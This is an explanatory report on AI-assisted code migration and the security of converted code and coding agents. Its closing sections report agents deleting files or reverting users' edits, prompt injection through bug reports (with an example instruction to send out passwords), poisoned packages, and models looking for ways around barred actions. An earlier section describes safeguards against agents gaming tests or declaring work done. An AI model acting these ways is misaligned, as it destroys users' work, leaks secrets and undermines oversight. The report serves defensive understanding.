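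The $120,000 covered tokens but not salaries. It comes to 15 cents per line of Rust, close to the 17 cents for Bun, so the figure is plausible. If a senior engineer costs $400,000 a year including overheads, 14.5 weeks of Toub's time would add about $110,000, and the reviewers' time would add more. Toub estimates that the job would previously have taken a whole team a year or two. At the same rate, five engineers would have cost $2 million a year, so the saving is still large when salaries are included.

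The headline also omits how thoroughly people checked the code. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours to read them, more than four times the working hours in the whole project. The average pull request must have contained at least 6,250 lines, which would take about 21 hours to read at that speed. Confidence in the port therefore has to come mostly from automated tests, selective review and how the program behaves in use.

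Jovanović reports that in GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times faster when it ran as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster when it ran inside the application that used it. Running it inside the application was still optional in October. These benchmarks can't show that the new code behaves like the old, because a program that skips some of its work will also finish sooner.

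### Research systems and unfinished ports

Researchers have tried to automate both the translation and the checking, but many earlier tools each handle only one pair of languages. C2Rust, which translates C to Rust by fixed rules, has more than 100,000 lines of code. Six languages form 30 source-and-target pairs, so building a separate tool for each would take a lot of work.

ReCodeAgent uses language models and general-purpose tools to avoid this. One agent studies the old program and looks for equivalent libraries in the new language. A second lists the functions to translate, chooses their new names and writes an empty outline of the program. A third translates the code and its tests. A fourth runs the translated tests, writes more tests for functions they don't reach, and sends failures back to the third. The agents get much of their information from language servers, the programs code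 editors use to find where a function is defined or used. Supporting another language mostly means installing its server.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues tested the system on 118 real projects, translating C and Go to Rust, Java to Python, and Python to JavaScript. On average, 99.4% of the translated code compiled and 86.5% of the tests passed. Translating and checking a project took 57 minutes and cost $15.30. Removing the fourth agent lowered the test pass rate by 30.3 percentage points, more than removing either of the first two did. Translations by two simpler agents, used for comparison, passed only about a quarter of the tests.

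These are strong results for a benchmark, but about one test in seven still failed, and the average project had only 1,975 lines. The Copilot runtime has about 400 times as many lines of Rust. In the translated tests, 99.3% of the assertions were equivalent to the originals, but in a suite of 10,000 assertions, the other 0.7% would be 70 checks that might pass even when the result is wrong.

Interpreters, which run programs written in another language, are easier to compare than some other kinds of program. Any existing script can serve as a test if the old and new interpreters should produce the same output for it. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) presents Reboot, a system that has translated six interpreters. Interpreters are also useful to translate because they often process untrusted input and suffer from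 memory flaws, which the new version should not reproduce.

A program can pass every test and still lack something the tests never use, such as the code that handles a rare error. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silently unfinished port" for a translation that looks complete but lacks required behaviour. A small example is Bun's temporary limit on file names, which an agent failed to replace.

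CodeMeepo accepts a port only if it meets three conditions. The port must build in its new environment. It must pass a test suite that someone outside the migration finalized beforehand. Every component of the old program within the agreed scope must also have a real implementation in the new one, not just an empty function with the right name. The system records which new components do the job of each old one, and there may be several, because one old function can become three new ones.

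The work is divided into milestones. The first only requires the program to build and start, and later ones add features in order. At each milestone, one agent translates the code and another runs the new tests along with those from earlier milestones. The translator sees the number of failures and a diagnosis, but not the tests, so it can't easily write code that merely fits them. The diagnosis may still reveal some expected answers. The translator can write its own tests to help locate faults, but these don't count towards acceptance because it could weaken them instead of fixing the code.

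Once the milestones are done, a separate parity checker compares the old and new programs and reports anything missing or left as a placeholder. It has no tool for editing files, so it can't remove a gap by changing either program. Each gap becomes a new milestone, and the checker runs again once those are done. An ordinary program following fixed rules controls what happens next and when to stop, so an agent can't end the work by declaring it finished. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that this program relies on the agents' reports and can't correct a mistaken one. The parity checker is itself a language model and may miss the same subtle difference that the translator missed.

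Habibi and colleagues compared CodeMeepo with ReCodeAgent, using the same model for both, on nine subjects in three language pairs:

| Subject | Tests | Passed by CodeMeepo | Passed by ReCodeAgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Java to Python | 1,180 | 1,166 | 1,029 |
| C to Rust | 63 | 63 | 47 |
| Production daemon | 105 | 105 | 53 |

The daemon, a program that runs in the background, came closest to the conditions of a real migration. ReCodeAgent passed only half of the daemon's tests. CodeMeepo then went through five rounds of optimisation, which improved five of the daemon's ten benchmarks by more than 5%. The daemon read from its hardware 21.6% less often and used 12.2% less processor time when idle.

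CodeMeepo's translator receives diagnoses from the fixed test suite while it works. If the final scores come from the same suite, as seems likely, they partly measure how well the system repairs failures it has already been shown. The 3/*n* rule also can't give a mismatch rate from 105 passes out of 105, because people chose those tests rather than sampling them at random from customers' requests. A stronger comparison would hold back a second set of tests until the end, or run the finished daemon beside the old one on real hardware and count the differences.

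## Changing code across thousands of repositories

Most migrations inside a large company are less dramatic than the Bun port. Replacing an old build tool, number format or test library may take only a few changed lines in each program, but those changes may be needed in thousands of repositories belonging to hundreds of teams. The people running the migration have never seen most of that code, and its owners have to approve every change.

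Bloomberg, the financial data company, used to handle low-priority code changes by publishing instructions for each team to follow, so every team ran into the same problems separately. Now a central team writes the instructions for a pipeline, which makes the changes and sends them to the code's owners. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to 2,333 of those changes.

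### The procedure

Google's advertising business stored the ID numbers of users, merchants and campaigns as 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. It was going to run out of IDs, so it had to switch to 64-bit integers. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains the work with an imaginary toy shop. Changing the definition of `toy_id` means editing one word, but any code that handles the ID may need to change too.

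The first step is to find that code. A text search for `toy_id` also finds the unrelated `toy_id_processed`, and it misses code that receives the ID under another name. Google instead used an index of its whole codebase to find everything that refers to the ID, then everything that refers to those places, up to five steps away. Google deliberately included too many places because missing one is worse than including an extra one.

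Simple rules then sort the results. A test that uses a small ID, such as 5, needs a larger one, because it would never catch a program that fails on large IDs. The first line of a function usually needs no change. Places that the rules can't classify go to a developer.

For the rest, a model receives the whole file with the likely lines marked and makes three attempts. Other software discards any attempt that changes only the spacing, doesn't compile or makes a test fail. If no attempt survives, a developer edits the file by hand. A developer reviews the successful changes and sends each one to the team that owns the code.

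The last step is to roll out the changes in waves. Only two of Google's IDs were used widely enough to need this, and the system did not help with it. Google automated this step in a later migration, which let programs written for x86 processors also run on Arm ones. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that moves an application to Arm machines a few copies at a time and compares their crashes and errors with those of the x86 copies. If the Arm copies do much worse, the system takes the application off Arm, reports a bug to its owners and tries again in 30 days.

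### Which edits need a model

A fixed rule is enough when the edit is the same everywhere. In the Arm migration, Google's tool for large-scale changes produced 84% of the 38,156 commits, many of which added a single line to a settings file. The tool's commits contained only 14% of the changed lines, but line counts are misleading here because 19 trivial commits, such as one deleting an old tool, made up nearly a third of all the lines.

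The toy shop has an edit that is harder to write as a rule. One function uses the top bit of the ID to tell whether a toy is new. The top bit of a 32-bit number is bit 31, and that of a 64-bit number is bit 63:

```java
firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31)   // before
firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 63)   // after
```

The function already accepts 64-bit numbers, so the old line would still compile but give wrong answers. A rule that replaced every 31 with 63 would also change unrelated values, such as the number of days in January. A model can read the function and work out what the 31 means.

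The drawback is that a model's mistakes vary. A faulty rule is wrong in the same way everywhere, so an engineer can correct it once and run it again. If a model gets 1% of 2,000 repositories wrong, the 20 mistakes may be unrelated. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) recommends using models mainly to write the edits and conventional tools for most of the searching and checking.

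Christopher and colleagues also tested a model on work that rules couldn't do. They undid 245 past changes from the Arm migration and asked an agent to repair the builds and tests that broke. The agent succeeded 30% of the time, but it used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now well behind the best models.

### Bloomberg's two pipelines

Bloomberg started the project in October 2025, experimented for three months, and ran two campaigns from January 2026. One moved C++ projects from an in-house build tool to CMake, a widely used public one. The other repackaged Python programs that had shared one set of supporting libraries, so that each package now lists and includes its own.

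Both pipelines use a model for only part of the work. Conventional software first sorts the repositories into groups with a similar structure, collects facts about each one and puts them into a prompt. The model then carries out the migration. Conventional software checks the result and sends any errors back to the model up to three times. The model also writes the description that the owners read.

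The team had tried using a model for the sorting as well, but the model could put the same package in different groups on different runs. The team now looks up each package in a table.

The C++ projects all describe their builds in the same format, so the model only has to extract the source files, libraries and settings from the old build file into a structured list. A template then turns the list into the new file. If the template has a bug, one correction fixes it for every project. A run takes 48 seconds on average. Nearly 1,900 of the projects were uniform enough for a converter to handle without a model.

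The Python programs range from single scripts to mixtures of Python and C++, and the team sorted them into 18 categories. Here the model edits the files itself, which takes 7.2 minutes on average. The team wrote detailed instructions and checks for only three categories, covering 337 of 1,880 tasks. Tasks in the other 15 categories got a general prompt meant to give the owners a starting point. For a category of 20 repositories or fewer, writing special instructions would have taken more effort than it saved.

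During the project, the team moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Some workarounds that had taken weeks to build became less necessary, and the team let the model do more of the writing. The team never let it do any of the checking, because a missed mistake could affect hundreds of repositories.

### Facts that are missing from the source code

The new Python packages have to list the libraries they need, and the source code doesn't fully determine which ones those are. For example, a program that contains `import yaml` needs the PyYAML package. If the model picks the wrong package, the program still builds and passes Bloomberg's checks, but fails when somebody runs it.

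The source code also doesn't show which version of Python runs the program in production, which library versions are on those machines, or whether anyone still uses a particular script. Those facts depend on how people have deployed the program and can change without anyone editing the code. At Bloomberg, different groups of machines have different library versions, so a choice that works on one group can fail on another.

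Bloomberg's production systems record which scripts run and which modules (pieces of importable code) they load. The pipeline compares these records with the source:

| In the source | Loaded in production | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Lists the package, with the version now in use |
| Yes | No | Lets the model decide, since only a test or dead code may use it |
| No | Yes | Usually leaves it out, since another package probably brings it in |

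The last case can also be a plugin that the program loads by name at runtime. The pipeline flags repositories with such modules as needing more care. The logs can also miss scripts that rarely run.

Corchero and colleagues call the production data essential, a judgement based on their earlier trials. They never ran the pipeline without the data for comparison, so nobody has measured how many failures it prevents.

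### What happened to the changes

The figures cover pull requests opened by 30 April 2026 and their status on 30 June:

| | C++ builds | Python packages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate repositories | about 6,700 | about 1,900 |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Most owners made no decision, but those who did accepted 81% of the C++ changes and 33% of the Python ones. Corchero and colleagues think this is largely because the pipeline could build each C++ project and run its tests before anyone saw the change. A Python package could pass every check and still fail after deployment, so its owners took on more of the risk. But two campaigns aren't enough to separate this from other possible causes, since the C++ projects were also more alike, their campaign started earlier,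 and a part-time engineer helped with the reviews.

Some rejected changes were still useful. Owners rejected a Python change in 51 repositories, but in 34 of these they later did the migration themselves, and in 14 of those 34 they reused most of the pipeline's work. Some had closed the original change only because they couldn't edit it. One developer called the change very useful but complained that it had broken some unit tests, which the pipeline hadn't run.

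Many Python tasks never reached an owner. The pipeline produced a pull request for 80% of the tasks in the easiest of the three main categories and for about 55% in the other two. It deliberately produced none for most of the remaining tasks, because the collected facts showed that the migration wouldn't be safe.

The team estimates that a C++ migration takes about two days by hand and a Python one takes one or two. By those estimates, the 729 merged changes replaced more than 1,400 days of work. The estimates come from the people who built the system, and the total doesn't subtract the time spent building the pipelines or reviewing the changes.

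### Google's 39 migrations and what followed

Google had spent about two years moving one ID to 64 bits by hand. With the new system, three developers migrated 39 IDs in twelve months. They submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, which Ziftci and colleagues count in characters.

The model wrote the first version of 74% of the changes and made 69% of the edits. But developers revised about half of the model's changes before submitting them, so only 36% of all changes were the model's work alone. Developers wrote the other 26% from scratch, often because the model had altered only the formatting, added pointless comments or made irrelevant edits.

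The three developers estimated that the system halved migration time compared with earlier manual migrations. Nobody timed the work, and the developers had helped shape the system with their feedback. Ziftci and colleagues note that the estimate roughly matches the model's share of the edits, but that is weak support. If a model makes 69% of the edits and saves time only on those, the total time halves only if editing originally took up at least 72% of it. The system also helped find the code and run the tests, so the estimate could still be right.

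Google has since reported a much larger time saving on another kind of migration. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said a complex migration had gone six times faster than would have been possible a year before. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called the figure "pretty impossible to fact-check". *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) identifies the job as moving machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, two Google frameworks for building them.

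*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for the speed-up from two models. One had taken a person about 16 hours to convert, and took about two hours with the agents. The other had taken 32 hours, and took five with the agents. These times include reviewing and fixing the agents' code until the model could be trained, but not putting the model into production. For small public models, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times.

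The agents' output also needed more repair when the models being converted were larger. All of it built successfully, but the two largest of six test models scored 65% and 59% on a checklist of what each converted model should contain. A single agent without special instructions scored 9% and 22% on the same two.

### Old Java and COBOL

The best data on ageing code comes from Google's old Java tests. A group of teams still used JUnit 3, an outdated testing library, and developers kept copying the old style into new code. A person can convert such a test fairly easily, but there were too many special cases to convert them all with fixed rules. Nikolov and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model helped Google convert 5,359 files in three months, changing more than 149,000 lines. About 87% of the code the model generated was committed unchanged.

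Tests are a fairly safe place to start, since a bad conversion doesn't directly break anything customers use. Google's replacement of Joda-Time, an old Java library for dates and times, is closer to the work inside a business system. Joda-Time has a type for the interval between two moments that Java's standard library lacks. Replacing that type can mean changing every component that exchanges intervals, or adding temporary code to convert between old and new. Google's experts estimated an 89% time saving on small groups of connected files, but large groups were still difficult in early 2025.

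Many bank and government systems still run on COBOL, a language from 1959, but there is less evidence about converting it. Corchero and colleagues cite one research project on 100 COBOL programs, in which a specialised checker caught errors that a language model missed when it judged the code alone.

### Why approval becomes the bottleneck

If a migration takes five days and the owners spend one of them reviewing, testing and deploying the change, even instant code generation can make it only five times faster. When generating the code takes almost no time, nearly all the remaining work falls to the owners.

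Owners often have little reason to merge these changes. Bloomberg's old build tool still worked, and neither campaign had a deadline, unlike an urgent security repair. An owner who merged the change would have to deal with any failure, while the benefit would be slightly easier maintenance years later. This probably explains why many owners put it off.

Bloomberg's pipelines opened pull requests in a few short bursts, but owners merged them at a steady pace. Opening the requests faster would only have made the queue longer. Owners were still merging at the same rate two months after the last C++ request, so the final number of merges is probably higher than the June figure.

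Corchero and colleagues suggest that companies like Google, which keep nearly all their code in one repository, face the problem in a different form. They still face some of it. The 595 changes to Google's IDs went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams and 12 time zones. During the JUnit migration, the speed of review determined how fast the work went, and Google limited how many changes it generated each week.

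Google began its Arm migration by asking owners to approve the changes. Owners refused 5% of them over the first 300 or so packages, but only 0.6% over roughly the next 600, as people came to trust the automation and Google chose its targets more carefully. In the final phase, Google approved the changes centrally, without asking most owners. In one large group of applications, monitoring reversed fewer than 0.8% of the moves to Arm in that phase.

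Central approval was reasonable there because the edits were nearly identical and software could detect and undo a bad one. Bloomberg's Python changes had neither advantage. Its team now wants owners to request those changes when they are ready to deploy them. That would reduce unwanted pull requests but might leave many programs on the old system.

### One engineer, one month, one million lines

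In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, advertised a job on his team helping to translate Microsoft's largest systems into Rust. Hunt wrote that he wanted to use AI and algorithms to eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030, and that his guiding target was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code".

Many readers took this as a plan to rewrite Windows, which Microsoft denied to Windows Latest (*Microsoft denies rewriting Windows 11 using AI*, 2025). Four days after the advertisement, Hunt added that his team's research project was about translating code between languages, and that Rust wasn't necessarily the end point. Techzine's *Microsoft engineer says Windows isn’t being rewritten to Rust with AI* said that the original wording had invited the misunderstanding, and that Hunt's team probably still hoped to remove all the C and C++ eventually.

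The target leaves little time for human review, since an engineer reading 300 lines an hour would cover only about 5% of the million lines in a month.

In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen, a professor of software engineering in Delft, admires the ambition and allows that Microsoft might manage it, but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that AI will let a few engineers modernise a system of several million lines in months. He worries that board members in government and finance, who would love to believe it, might put off work on their old systems while they wait.

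Van Deursen lists five steps that should come first: separating the system into parts that a team can replace one at a time, making sure people understand what it is supposed to do, making the code more uniform, writing thorough tests, and making it possible to run old and new versions side by side. AI can help with some of this work, but each step still takes a lot of money and effort.

The 2026 ports show that the target isn't absurd. Sumner's agents wrote about a million lines of Rust in 11 days, but a stable release took another 14 weeks. Toub's port of the Copilot runtime averaged about 240,000 lines a month, and colleagues reviewed the work. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) concludes that one person with AI agents can now port a big project if it has good tests.

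That condition is one of van Deursen's five steps, and the year's other cases support more of them. Anthropic had to run its old and new API side by side to find differences that the tests had missed. Bloomberg had far more success with its uniform C++ projects than with its varied Python ones. None of these cases involved a tax or pension system that has few tests and whose rules nobody fully remembers, so they don't answer van Deursen's objection.

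There is still a case for waiting. Bloomberg spent weeks on workarounds that a newer model made less necessary, and a board that translates its system in 2028 will probably pay less than one that starts now. But that is a reason to delay only the translation, because the employees who know why a pension program treats one group of widows differently may have retired by then, and a better model won't have access to what they know.

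## Checking converted code and coding agents for security problems

A migration can create security problems without anyone meaning harm. The new code may contain vulnerabilities, some copied from the old program and some new. The agents that write it may also delete work, leak passwords or install hostile software. Parity tests reveal little of this, because a program can behave exactly like the old one and still be easy to attack.

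### What a memory-safe language prevents

Safe Rust, meaning Rust without `unsafe` blocks, catches mistakes in releasing memory and also stops a program from reading or writing past the end of a block of memory. The compiler can't always predict which position in a list a program will access, so the program checks each position as it runs and stops if it is out of range. An attacker who can trigger this repeatedly can keep a server offline, but that is much better than letting them overwrite its memory.

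The compiler has no idea who should be allowed to see what. Suppose the shop's invoicing program contains this function after its move from Python to Rust:

```rust
fn show_invoice(db: &Database, id: u64) -> Option<Invoice> {
    db.find_invoice(id)
}
```

This is safe Rust, but it never checks whose invoice it is returning. If nothing else in the program does, a customer could read other people's invoices by requesting other invoice numbers. If the Python version had the same gap, the port has copied it. A parity test would then fail if someone fixed the gap, because the old program returns the invoice and the fixed one does not.

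A port can also expose an old bug. After an agent left a temporary, lower limit on file names in Bun's Rust port, real projects began to run code that accessed one position past the end of a list. The agents had copied this bug from the Zig code, where a higher limit had kept it from being triggered. The Rust version checked the position and stopped instead of writing past the end, but Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux had no such check.

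In another case, the Zig code ignored a stray last byte in some malformed text, while the Rust function that replaced it stopped the whole program. On a server that accepts text from strangers, this crash would be a new vulnerability. Bun's team has fixed both faults.

### Bun's unsafe code

The Rust compiler can't check memory addresses that come from C or C++ code. About a fifth of Bun is C++, and it includes several C and C++ libraries, so it needs many `unsafe` blocks. In July 2026 Sumner said these blocks held about 4% of Bun's Rust, or some 27,000 lines. Most were a single line.

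The other 96% isn't automatically safe, because an unsafe block can pass an invalid address to ordinary code. Rust programmers call a function sound if no program written entirely in safe Rust can cause undefined behaviour through it. The language doesn't specify the result of undefined behaviour, which may have no noticeable effect, crash the program or let an attacker exploit it.

By 16 May, two days after the merge, someone had reported an unsound function in Bun's issue tracker. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example, which in simplified form is:

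```rust
let path = PathString::init(&text);
drop(text);      // releases the memory
path.slice();    // still refers to it
```

The compiler would normally reject this, but an unsafe block inside `PathString` had discarded the information about how long the text would last, so the code compiled. Sumner had moved to Rust to avoid this kind of mistake. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a proposed fix marked `init` as unsafe. That label forces every caller to use an unsafe block and take responsibility for keeping the text in memory, but the compiler doesn't check that they do.

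Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated review from 21 May, supports the wider complaint. Its first recommended step was to fix "the safe functions that are wrong today". No released version of Bun contained the port yet, although the Random Chaos headline used the word "ships".

The audit counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. Agents had already been removing unsafe code before the merge, and *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counts 27 merges from that work in two days. Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe` in July, so most of the removal the audit proposed had not yet been done.

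Miri, a tool that runs a Rust program and reports undefined behaviour, can catch mistakes like the one in `PathString`. Bun's team now uses it on a growing part of the code. But according to Rust's documentation, Miri can find problems only in the runs it observes and can't establish that a function is sound. It would have missed the mistake in `PathString` if no test had released the text early.

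The boundary with C libraries is harder to check, because the rules for using a library often don't appear in its function definitions. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) explains that an auditor has to read the code on both sides, work out the rule, and write a program that breaks it. Language models have recently become good at this kind of work.

After the merge, Bun's team completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude Code Security and addressed the findings. Sumner doesn't say how many findings there were or how severe they were, so the 11 rounds show the team's effort more than the code's safety.

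The team also began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which interpret JavaScript, CSS and other formats. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and uses it to make further inputs. When the fuzzer finds a bug, Claude reproduces it and proposes a fix, which a person reviews. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes.

That is encouraging for the parsers, but fuzzers mostly look for crashes. A fuzzer could call `show_invoice` 100 billion times without detecting that the function was giving invoices to the wrong customers.

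### Code that works and code that is secure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had to fill in functions, write whole files or rebuild a large part of a repository. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

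The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code for 89.1% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 24.7%, so on nearly two thirds of the tasks its code worked but failed the security tests.

Ordinary code should do better than this. Each task came from a place where a programmer had already made a serious mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. The differences between kinds of flaw are more useful for a migration:

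| Kind of flaw | Example | Working and secure | Does safe Rust prevent it? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Memory safety | Writing past the end of a list | 34.3% | Mostly |
| Path and file handling | A file name that leads outside the intended folder | 24.3% | No |
| Injection | A customer's text that runs as a command | 23.9% | No |
| Access control | A customer reading someone else's invoice | 18.3% | No |
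| Information exposure | A reply that includes private data | 0.7% | No |

The percentages are averages over the six agents. None of the tasks used Rust, so the last column is inferred from the language's rules. Moving to Rust therefore helps most with the flaws that agents already avoid most often. Wu and colleagues suggest that a careful programmer routinely checks for the end of a list, whereas the code may not show which data is private.

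Other benchmarks show a similar gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best combination of agent and model on the 105 C and C++ tasks in *SecureVibeBench* (2025) produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time. SecureVibeBench scans for new flaws besides the one each task was designed around. On 186 Python tasks in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness had a functional pass rate of 93.01% and a security pass rate of 28.49%.

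*When Code Crosses Borders* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often translating code introduces vulnerabilities. Five models produced 6,000 translations of short files, and between 28.6% and 45% of each model's translations introduced a new vulnerability. The rate was 18.2% for C and C++ to Rust and 45.9% for flaws typical of web programs. Many of the web failures came from poor input checks or from choosing the wrong equivalent of a library function. The newest of these models dates from March 2025, so current rates are probably lower. The difference between Rust and the web programs is more likely to last, because it depends partly on what the Rust compiler rejects.

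### How agents copy old flaws

An agent doing a literal port reads a lot of old code, so it matters whether flaws in that code spread into the code it writes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. Each agent had to write a missing piece of code at a place where a memory flaw had once existed. The two tasks in a pair were identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and less secure in the other.

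The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so strong security skills didn't prevent the copying. In another experiment, agents wrote web applications in a repository that already held other applications. When those applications were insecure, the share of correct, secure results was only 3.4 percentage points lower than with no existing applications. The effect was probably smaller because the agents didn't need the existing applications for their task.

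Agents are probably even more likely to copy from existing code in a literal port, because the old function is the closest possible match for the new one. Sun and colleagues also found that agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing style, and the rulebook for a literal port contains much the same instruction.

Redesigning code may remove some of its old flaws. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure more often when it rebuilt part of a repository than when it filled in a missing function. They suggest that the code surrounding a missing function makes an agent more likely to recreate the original flaw. But a redesign can also drop a check whose purpose nobody documented.

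### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with four of the agents after adding one sentence that asked for secure code. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by about 16 points for both Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. The sentence takes almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave it out.

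In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that a general security reminder improved results by only 1.3 points on 145 tasks from real repositories. Some of the resulting code also rejected legitimate input. Different models and tasks may explain part of the contrast with Wu and colleagues' result. Another likely reason is that the models in this test received a single file and couldn't explore the rest of the repository. Wu and colleagues' agents could, so they were able to check other files when reminded about security.

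Agents seldom look for security safeguards without a reminder. In Yu and colleagues' tests, only 9% of searches named a security concept, and the agents came across the relevant safeguard in 27–36% of runs. The agents produced more working code than the best retrieval method on the same model, but hardly any more code that was secure. *DualGauge* (2025) likewise found that turning a model into an agent didn't reliably close the gap between working and secure code when the only guide was a written specification.

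One task came from OpenEMR, a program for medical records. An old version let any logged-in user amend a patient's record, and the rule about who should have permission appeared only in the code for a different page. The models wrote no secure version in 18 attempts when given only the file to be completed. They wrote one when given general security advice. Other attempts checked only that the user had logged in, or required administrator rights, which would have locked out doctors. The models wrote 12 secure versions when given the relevant code, and four other attempts checked the permission too late.

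A migration's rulebook should include the specific permission rules, such as which employees may change a patient's record, because an agent can't work them out from an instruction like "make it secure."

### Adding a security reviewer

When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code the agents had just written, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. If two reviewers each missed 30.1% of flaws independently, about 9% would get past both, but two copies of the same model are unlikely to miss flaws independently.

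Having different models review one another's code should help. For 44.0% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents Wu and colleagues tested produced working, secure code, while the best single agent did so for 25.1%. That suggests the agents make different mistakes, although Wu and colleagues didn't test whether they could catch one another's.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* goes further and has the reviewer attack the changed code. If an attack works, the coding agent gets a record of it and tries again, for up to five rounds. This improved security in every reported configuration, although the same model wrote and attacked the code. A working attack may also be harder to dismiss than a reviewer's opinion. Wu and colleagues found that when Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes argued that the test was too strict.

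Bun's adversarial reviewers checked that the Rust code matched the original Zig, so a vulnerability copied faithfully from the Zig could pass review. A security reviewer needs to be allowed to flag problems in the original code as well.

Automatic scanners are useful alongside tests that attack the code, but they are a poor substitute for those tests. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, scanners missed 40% of the code that the researchers' attacks broke.

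### Agents that destroy work

An agent can also do damage while it writes the code. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete files or discard changes permanently. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt this when they found the user's edits. For example, if a programmer fixes a line while the agent is working, the agent might undo the fix along with any other changes it doesn't recognise as its own.

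To discourage coding agents from reverting users' edits, OpenAI added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.2-Codex. During practice tasks, the simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it finished without reverting them. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI kept this training and added instructions to the harness telling the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits.

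In a large port, the conflicting edits may come from other agents, as happened early in the Bun port.

Newer models seem more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated office software, with confusing instructions and permissions meant to provoke mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. With instructions about when to ask for confirmation, neither model took any. These weren't coding tasks, though, and keeping a copy of the repository that the agents can't reach is still an easy precaution.

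### Hostile instructions and poisoned packages

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in somebody else's code. It can work because the harness adds everything the agent reads to the same prompt as the user's request. For example, an attacker might write in a bug report that any AI system reading it should send the project's passwords to an outside address. The agent should treat this as text to analyse, but it sometimes follows the instruction instead.

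The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks of this kind. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries. Most files contain no attack, but an attacker who can post bug reports can keep trying.

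A poisoned package is a software library that contains malicious code. Installing a package often runs some of its code immediately, so the attack may work even if the agent doesn't follow any malicious instructions. Attackers can publish packages under names that resemble popular ones, or take over a genuine package and release a malicious update.

A migration increases this risk because the new program needs replacements for many of the old one's libraries at about the same time. An agent that guesses a plausible package name may install something an attacker published under that name. Tests won't reveal the attack if the package also does its advertised job.

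### Limiting what an agent can reach

Since models still make mistakes, the software around them should limit the damage. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs each agent in an isolated container with network access off by default. On a user's computer, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that also blocks network access and limits file edits to the current project. If an agent follows malicious instructions in a bug report, it then has no direct way to send passwords to an attacker.

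Enforced limits are more dependable than written ones. In one set of tests where models received an error message or policy notice barring them from going further, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes the stakes were mostly low and its usual safeguards were off.

The limits can get in the way. For example, a firewall kept Microsoft's agent from downloading the packages it needed for .NET. Users of Codex can approve a command outside the sandbox or allow access to particular websites. OpenAI advises limiting access to trusted domains and warns that internet access can lead to prompt injection and leaked credentials. A team can avoid some of these problems by installing approved packages first and then running the agents offline.

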